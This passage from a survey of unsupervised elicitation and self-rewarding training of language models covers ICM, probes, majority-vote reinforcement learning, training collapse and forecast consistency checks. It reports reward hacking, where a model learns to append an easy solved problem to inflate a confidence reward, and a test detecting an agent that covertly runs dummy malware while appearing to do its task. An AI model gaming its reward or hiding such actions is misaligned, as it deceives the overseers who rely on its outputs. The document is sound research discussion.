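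Compute is a more predictable problem. Each step of the search predicts every existing label again, so n labels take at least 1 + 2 + … + n predictions, or roughly n²/2. Ten times the data therefore takes about a hundred times as many predictions, from about 33,000 for 256 examples to 3.3 million for 2,560. With Llama 3.1 70B, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes, and its compute grows only in proportion to the data.

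Because ICM requires so much computation, Alizadeh and colleagues sampled only 2,024 of Norm Bank's roughly 1.7 million judgements. The version of ICM that relabels whole folds avoids most of this computation, but it also gives up the step-by-step search, which makes it rather similar to bootstrapping.

### True labels in the TruthfulQA rule

The logical rule that ICM used for TruthfulQA has a flaw that inflates its results. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule requires any two answers to have the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. Applying it requires the golden labels, which an unsupervised method isn't supposed to have. A sound rule would instead prevent two contradictory answers to the same question from both being labeled true.

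One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. Four of the answers offered, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same golden label, so the rule in effect reveals that they are either all true or all false. A model that has learned that London is a capital can therefore reject Saint Petersburg without any information about it. The four answers also contradict one another, so marking them all true would probably make the labels harder to predict, which would push the search towards correctly marking them all false.

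It isn't clear how much this inflated the score. Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the leak can't explain most of the result. Their comparison with GPT-4o suggests that it may explain some of it. Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels beat the same models fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels by about two points on the maths task and three on Alpaca, but by nine on TruthfulQA. The larger gap may also be because GPT-4o's labels differ from the benchmark's on common misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky rule to make their results comparable, so their consistency results on TruthfulQA have the same problem.

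### When the training set grows

All the results so far come from about 2,000 training examples. The maths and Alpaca datasets have over ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their experiments with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

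In the runs that collapsed, the model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then used its updated weights to label the next 512, so its mistakes could build up. Labelling all the examples once at the start prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no benefit.

The researchers think golden labels do better on the larger sets because a model mostly learns to use what it already knows in a small training run, but also learns something new in a large one. Its own labels are much less useful for learning new things. If they are right, matching golden labels on 2,000 examples is a fairly easy test. They didn't run ICM itself on the larger sets, so it might have done better. However, in Wen and colleagues' own tests on Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels also did better once there were 5,000 of them.

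### What the usual benchmarks leave out

If random labels recover more than half the gap on a benchmark, the benchmark is little help in choosing a method to trust on a hard problem. Many of the same researchers therefore built harder tests. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues identified three conditions that standard benchmarks lack and real tasks often have. A feature other than truth may be more salient to the model. The right answers may be nearly all "true" or nearly all "false". Some questions may have no answer the model could reasonably be sure of.

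They compared zero-shot prompting, random labels, bootstrapping, CCS and the principal-component variant, none of which uses correct labels. They didn't run ICM because bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy with far less computation. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on easy questions with known answers, hoping it will also work on hard ones. For the easy questions, they used statements that one number is larger than another. They used methods trained on the correct labels for the hard task as a ceiling.

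Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B and some used the 70B version, and the models had to judge each statement without reasoning step by step. Both models date from 2024, so current ones might do better. Other parts of the set-up favoured the unsupervised probes. The researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems, and used the true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

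### Features more salient than the truth

In Canavan and colleagues' first test, the model sees a correct and a wrong solution to a maths problem and judges which is better. One of the two, chosen at random, is given an irrelevant feature. In the version meant to test sycophancy, the prompt adds "a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's result, much like Alice's opinions in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In the other versions, that solution has extra punctuation or uses the past or future tense.

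| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | falls by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| Changed tense | within 2 points |

All three features are equally irrelevant, so the researchers attribute the difference to salience. For a model trained on human writing, what experts say is much more useful to track than the tense of a calculation. However, a professor is usually right about school maths, so it is reasonable for a model to give the professor's opinion some weight, even though the opinion in this test was random.

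The other datasets needed no additions. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels mostly followed political leaning, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy for every method except ensembles of principal-component probes.

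Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the task was to label whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

These failures are more worrying than ICM's failure to prefer poems about the sun, because that test gave the model no indication that the sun mattered. Here the prompt specified exactly what to judge, and most methods still picked out something else. One possible reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to check a politician's figures, while a statement's political leaning is obvious from its wording. Many tasks that people want help with would have the same problem, since the property that is hard to judge is often less obvious from the text.

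### Training sets that are nearly all safe

On maths problems, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component variant did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. When every solution was wrong, the methods did as well as on a balanced set, or better. Both imbalances should hurt CCS, because subtracting the averages removes much of the truth signal when one answer dominates.

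The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that the model represented some wrong solutions as more likely to be correct than others. Its activations would then still vary along the truth direction, and subtracting an average would not remove that variation.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had typed into a computer. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini was trying to complete a task. In the malicious ones, it pretended to work on the task while downloading and running dummy malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set, since real logs of an agent's behaviour would contain few or no attacks.

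When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. A method with an AUROC of 0.75 misranks one in four pairs of safe and malicious sequences. The mix of safe and malicious sequences can't affect the probe, because it trains only on statements about numbers. But on the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS with balanced data reached 0.75.

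A probe trained on which number is larger can help to detect malware, but the dataset makes this result hard to interpret. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that only recognised the weaker model's commands, and knew nothing about malware, would have an AUROC of about 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, which is higher than almost every method achieved. The 0.87 may therefore partly reflect who wrote the commands, and the low scores elsewhere are more disappointing.

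In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that performance on this dataset was low even when the data was balanced, because of other salient features such as text length.

### Questions without an answer

The third test mixes maths solutions with political value claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and value claims something in between.

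Canavan and colleagues measure this with relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. In each row of the invented example below, half the maths scores are +3 and half are −3, so their variance is 9.

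| Political scores | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 97% | confident only about maths |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% | equally confident about both |
| All +6 | 33% | separates politics from maths |

Some methods did well on the maths, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. These methods were about as confident on questions of value as on arithmetic.

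The low scores had different causes. CCS largely learned to tell maths from politics, as in the last row. The researchers acknowledge that the odd mixture of questions made this mistake easier. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions and marked all the liberal answers correct. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that reuses its own predictions, because once a few liberal answers in the prompt are marked "True", the next one is easy to predict. The resulting labels fit together very well, even though the political claims have no truth value for them to match.

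### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to add easy labelled data. An unsupervised method can find features that matter in the hard dataset but may choose the wrong one. Labels on easy questions specify the intended feature, but a probe trained on them may not generalize to hard questions. Combining the two approaches might reduce both problems. The simplest combination trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.

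The other remedy was ensembling, which combines many probes in the hope that some track the truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components. In one version, each probe votes, and the method reverses any probe that disagrees with the current majority on more than half the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them track political leaning, the majority vote will too.

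A second version combines both remedies by giving more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. The weight grows exponentially with a probe's AUROC on those questions, so a probe that scores 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Only the ensembles of principal components avoided the political trap on LIAR, but they failed on Civil Comments. In the test with value claims, the ensemble weighted by easy questions was less accurate on the maths. The researchers also tried the cluster normalisation that Laurito and colleagues had designed for distracting features, but it did not appreciably improve results when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

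As another possible fix, the researchers suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and then resampling to balance the training set. They add that this could also fail if the classifier follows the wrong feature. They didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results apply directly only to probes and prompts.

### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers could detect all these failures because they had the right answers and had hidden them from the methods. A developer who needs unsupervised elicitation doesn't have those answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to find AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method has learned to detect something other than lawbreaking, it will still return a score for every case, and the scores may look normal.

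The signals a developer can see don't reliably indicate accuracy. High confidence doesn't help much if a method is as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic. Coherence can also mislead. When Mahbub and colleagues added a few human answers to ICM's search, the coherence score fell even though accuracy rose. They had expected this because the fixed answers left the search less freedom, but a developer watching only the score would have concluded that the labels were getting worse.

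The obvious alternative is to test the method on a benchmark with known answers, which is how most methods in this field earned their reputation. This works only if the benchmark resembles the real task in relevant ways. A developer who had tested bootstrapping on ordinary maths problems would have had good reason to trust it, without any warning that it would mark every liberal opinion correct.

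Canavan and colleagues recommend harder evaluation datasets, including their own, but warn that real tasks may have problems that no benchmark anticipates. A reader of the earlier post on Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments raised the related worry that developers will patch each known failure with a little extra training data and declare the problem solved. One of the researchers replied that a fix would be worth having if it also worked on stress tests other people had built, and that training on easy examples often fails to carry over to hard ones that are different enough.

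## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

ICM and bootstrapping both build a set of labels and then train a model on it. Another large group of methods, most of them from 2025, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that agree with one another. Because the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, its pseudo-labels can improve or get worse.

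These methods rely on wrong answers being scattered. There are many ways to get a maths problem wrong, so if several attempts end in the same number, that number is more likely to be right. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced one of the earlier of these methods, reports a correlation of 0.8 between vote share and accuracy.

### Eight samples and a vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version. It trains a model on a benchmark's questions without the benchmark's answers, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The vote uses 64 of the model's answers per question, but eight are enough to show the steps. Suppose five of a model's eight solutions end in 24, two in 18 and one in 30.

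1. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
2. The most common answer, 24, becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in 24, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group (0.625) and divides by the standard deviation (0.484). The result is called the advantage.
5. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

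The last two steps belong to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm that normally gets its rewards from golden answers.

| Final answer | Solutions | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Share of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 |

If the right answer is 24, all eight rewards are the same as those from golden answers. If it is 18, seven of the eight rewards are wrong. The update then reinforces five wrong solutions and suppresses the two correct ones, so the next vote will probably favour 24 by a larger margin.

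Zuo and colleagues argue that even when the vote is wrong, most of the rewards are often still right. A weak model's wrong answers are scattered, so most of them differ from the wrong answer that won the vote and correctly get a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (a maths model from Alibaba) was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right.

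The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because an update can push the model towards a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose the eight solutions give seven different answers, all wrong, and only 18 appears twice. The six other solutions correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the eight rewards are correct. But the two solutions ending in 18 get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update pushes the model towards 18. If every solution got a reward of 0, all eight rewards would be correct, but every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

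### Other ways to score agreement

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* turns the votes into preference pairs. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one, and pairs with a wider voting margin get more weight in training. In the example above, the model would learn to prefer a solution ending in 24 to the one ending in 30.

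Exact matching works for numbers but not for answers in free text. Entropy-minimising policy optimization (EMPO), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced, first groups answers that mean the same thing. For free text, a small language model decides whether two answers are equivalent. Each answer's reward is its group's share of the samples, as in the last column of the table. Training on this reward lowers the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

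H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of group j. H is 0.90 in the example and would be zero if all eight answers agreed. EMPO skips questions where H is very high, because the largest group is then unreliable, and questions where H is very low, to avoid making the model overconfident.

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model's confidence in the wording of each response, without checking whether other responses reach the same conclusion. It measures confidence at each token by how far the model's predictions are from giving every possible next token the same probability, then averages this over the response.

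### What the methods gained

The table shows accuracy before and after test-time training on each benchmark, in percent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

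These models were trained on the test questions, but without the answers. Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. After training, it was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the training does more than copy the first round of votes.

The other methods came close to training with golden answers:

- *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, using Llama 3 8B, finished within one percentage point of training on golden labels on GSM8K and MATH. Only about a quarter of the MATH problems produced a clear majority, so the researchers had the model write new problems to make up the shortfall.
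- EMPO raised the average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly lower figures throughout, it was about a point ahead of GRPO with golden answers.
- Intuitor took Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for both golden answers and a majority vote. After the same maths training, its score on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two methods brought no improvement there.

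It is hard to tell how much of this is better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 73.0% on MATH problems, but they measured the untrained model differently. Zuo and colleagues got 32.7% and report a gain of 40 points, while Zhang and colleagues got 52.2% and report a gain of 21. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that an extra instruction in the prompt made the untrained model more accurate, so a large part of the bigger gain may come from fixing problems that a better prompt would also have fixed.

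Shorter answers may also explain part of the gain. In a test on MATH-500 problems sorted by difficulty, the untrained model's answers averaged around 2,000 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut them to between 600 and 1,000. Some of the untrained model's failures were probably answers cut off at the limit. The gains were largest on the easiest problems (45 points) and smallest on the hardest (17).

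EMPO's results outside maths show the same thing more directly. These are scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

| Qwen2.5 base model | No examples | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with golden answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| 7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

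Five examples improved the smallest model as much as full training did, with or without golden answers. For the larger models, EMPO improved scores by three to seven points more than the examples did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly helps a model choose among lines of reasoning it already had. When they allowed each model many attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, the untrained model matched the trained ones and sometimes did better.

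### Long training ends in collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough answer to that question, and they find that rewards from the model itself do not scale training very far. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked at least as well as rewarding agreement with reference answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five kinds of reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

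A simple calculation explains part of this. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the most that one round of training can do is raise it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) each time. With β = 1, an answer that starts at five in eight goes from 62.5% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is right.

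He and colleagues checked this on 25 single problems, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong, and in the other three the preferred answer changed.

Rewarding agreement can eventually lead a model to give the same final answer regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. When asked how much sugar a solution needs, the model correctly calculates 68.4 grams but gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, despite deriving the right formula. Because every sample ends in 0, they all earn the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that collapsed models wrote essentially random text followed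 by the same final answer to almost any question.

He and colleagues found that other rewards fail differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Intuitor's measure of confidence was among the slowest to degrade. Zhao and colleagues had reported no reward hacking with this measure as long as the model being trained also computed the confidence scores. When a frozen copy computed them, the model learned within about 100 updates to raise its score by appending an easy, already solved problem to its answers.

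### Why more questions make collapse likelier

The calculation above treats each question separately, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. It also doesn't explain why training set size matters so much. Although more data normally makes training safer, He et al. found that training was stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more.

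Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Every question in training shares the model's weights, so some changes to the weights move all the answers the same way, for example by making 0 more likely everywhere. With N questions, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model becomes sure of its separate answers more slowly as N grows. The shared bias gets a push from every question at once, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. It stops growing when the model has made up its mind on the individual questions, so a bigger training set gives it more time. Collapse should begin at about this many questions:

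N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G)

Here δ is the small chance imbalance that starts the process, λ is how strongly the answers depend on the shared bias, and G is larger when the model is less sure at the start. For a model that gives its most common answer five times in eight, as in the earlier example, and a δ of 0.01, the critical number is about 930 if λ is 0.1 and about 230 if λ is 0.2.

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse completely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory's predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse. The formula explains the pattern, but developers can't yet use it to calculate how many questions are safe because nobody has measured λ in a full-sized language model.

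He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy rose on two other maths benchmarks, so the improvement did not come from learning the correct answers to the training problems. Training on small sets can also do harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after training on a set of competition problems, the model sometimes got problems wrong that its initial majority vote had got right.

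In the same study by He and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model already trained in reasoning remained stable throughout. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with golden answers, so the researchers propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test for choosing a base model. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can only be checked with golden answers, although they say the test needs none. A user without golden answers would have to look for another sign of collapse, such as identical answers.

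For longer training, He and colleagues recommend rewards from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. These rewards don't get worse as the model changes, but they exist only for some tasks.

### Gains from random rewards

Like wrong pseudo-labels, random rewards can improve some models, so the content of the reward may matter less than it seems in those cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

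The review lists three competing explanations. One is that clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can move the model, may strengthen tendencies the model already has, such as Qwen's useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Another is that the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea and proposes that such training switches the model to retrieving stored answers.

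The remaining explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and its authors believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards and also replaced the questions with random tokens. The results for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still depended sharply on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt alone can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which even random updates may then reinforce.

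This complicates the results for agreement, because the largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, where random rewards also do best. Two results suggest that agreement still adds something. Test-time training raised Llama 3.1 8B by 15 points on MATH-500, and random rewards do little for Llama models. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, random rewards made training collapse while Intuitor kept improving. A study that reports only Qwen models and has no random-reward baseline can't separate the effect of agreement from the gain that random rewards would also produce.

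### Agreement across wordings of one question

A model's answers to a single prompt can all share a mistake caused by the prompt's wording. Rewording the question makes the votes somewhat more independent. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement between answers to a question and to its rephrasing, and training stayed stable where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed. It usually beat majority voting even when majority voting was trained on both the original and rephrased questions, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the difference. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong.

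*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary classification without reinforcement learning. The method puts each item into 4 to 15 prompt formats and collects the model's answer to each. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for every format. With ten formats, six "yes" answers are enough, and training skips the item if the answers split five-five.

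The loss has two parts. A standard cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the pseudo-label under every format. An alignment loss averages the predicted probabilities of the formats that support the majority most confidently, and pulls the other formats towards that average. An older method, swarm distillation, in effect pulled every format towards the average of all of them, including the bad ones.

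Across 11 datasets, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's agreement between formats rose by 11.6 points and its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) rose by 8.9. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1. Most of the benefit came from the pseudo-labels, since Qwen gained 11.7 points in agreement and 8.4 in F1 without the alignment loss.

| Dataset (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) | Agreement | F1 |
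|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WiC, the model's answers were already very consistent but mostly wrong, and training made them slightly more consistent and slightly more often wrong. Hejabi and colleagues found a similar problem on two other datasets where the majority answer was unreliable. They also used labelled validation data to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the method as tested isn't entirely unsupervised.

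It is also unclear whether the agreement losses add much beyond training on varied prompts. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (September 2026) compared several ways to make models less sensitive to wording. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from different kinds of task. One method, PPCL, penalises differences between the model's predictions for two wordings, and another, CoIN, pulls together its internal representations of equivalent prompts. Neither reliably beat simply training on many prompt templates, with only one in each batch. On Llama 3.2 1B, that simpler approach raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36.

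PPCL brought the Llama models' predictions closer together on the kinds of task used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new kinds. The gap between the best and worst prompt was still 40% to 57% of performance after every method.

This comparison did not include Flip-Flop Consistency, and every method in it used golden labels. Hejabi and colleagues report that Flip-Flop Consistency improved F1 on datasets outside the training set in 74 of 80 combinations. But they compare it with a model that had no such training, so the gains could come from training on many formats. The small contribution of their alignment loss also supports this explanation.

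Agreement is also harder to define for longer answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, point out that two summaries can be similar overall and still differ on a medical condition or a number. Such a difference barely changes a loss averaged over the whole text.

### Adding the model's own answers to weak labels

Pseudo-labels can also supplement labels from a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small models to stand in for human supervisors who know less than the model they are training. They trained a small model on ground-truth labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

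To stop the larger model from copying the mistakes, they added a confidence loss:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, weak label) + α·CE(f, own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the larger model's probability that a statement is true, and "own answer" is f rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding threshold changes so that half of each batch counts as true, which prevents the model from giving every statement the same answer. The weight α starts at zero and increases early in training, so the model first learns the task from the weak labels.

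Suppose the weak label is "false" (0), the larger model gives "true" a probability of 0.6, and α is 0.75. Without the extra term, training pulls the probability towards 0. With it, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so training makes the model more confident in its disagreement with the weak label. As with a majority vote, this helps if the larger model is right and reinforces its error if it is wrong.

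The method is only partly label-free. The larger model learns what the task is from weak labels, which come from a small model trained on golden labels. If the weak labels stand for human judgements, people are still labelling every training example, though inaccurately.

On language tasks, the confidence loss worked very well when the gap between the models was large. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, where the larger model had to learn which chat responses people prefer, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the researchers found no remedy that worked in every setting.

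That 2023 result is no longer a good guide to what is possible without reliable labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* later proved that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has built-in limits that other ways of using the same labels can avoid. ICM then removed the weak teacher, and its reward models sometimes beat ones trained on human labels. The two experiments measure different things, though, because ICM was compared with ordinary human labels rather than with the best a strong model could do.

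## Contradictions between forecasts, and the search for them

Majority voting and related methods compare a model's answers to a single question, but answers to different questions can also contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, we can tell before the tournament that at least one forecast is wrong.

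### Judging a model that nobody can mark

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to look for mistakes in models that may be better at a task than any human judge. They chose inputs whose correct answers must satisfy a relation that a person can check, and looked for answers that broke it.

The first experiments tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, which scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, doing so changed Leela's score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then lowered the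 chance to 0% after Black made that move. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven.

Language models did much worse on forecasts. Fluri and colleagues scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong contradictions in 11% of tests with negated questions, 13% of tests with reworded ones, and 16% of tests on quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. It had them in 59% of tests on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions on reworded questions.

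They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

### Ten checks and the questions they need

Paleka and colleagues concentrated on forecasting and tested ten rules. In the table, p is the probability that the model gives.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
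| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B), if A implies B |
| And | p(A and B) is no higher than p(A) or p(B), and no lower than p(A) + p(B) − 1 |
| Or | p(A or B) is no lower than p(A) or p(B), and no higher than their sum |
| AndOr | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) |
| Cond | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) |
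| CondCond | the same rule for three events |
| ExpEvidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) |

The researchers took 242 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated 2,621 from news articles (using 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy), and had a model invent 900 more that resolve by or in 2028. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, rewordings and combinations. For checks that need two events, a model rated how relevant the events were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant of 2,000 pairs for each check. This excludes unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

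Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical form, such as a "negation" whose detailed criteria weren't the exact opposite of the original's. This step matters because small differences are easy to miss. The title of one of the paper's sample questions is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the criteria accept a landing up to the end of 2030. A rewording based on the title alone would exclude landings during 2030, so a good forecaster should answer it differently.

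The forecasting model sees each question in a separate query, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

### The profit an arbitrageur can guarantee

Paleka and colleagues measure how bad a contradiction is by calculating how much an arbitrageur could earn from it whatever happens. They imagine a market maker whose prices move as people trade, because if prices were fixed, the arbitrageur could repeat the same trade forever and earn an unlimited amount. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns log p − log q if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms.

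Suppose a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation. A trader moves these prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The total profit on the two questions is

2 log p − log a − log(1 − b), if the event happens

2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b, if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first line and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. That happens at

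p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

and putting this p back into either line gives the profit:

V = −2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

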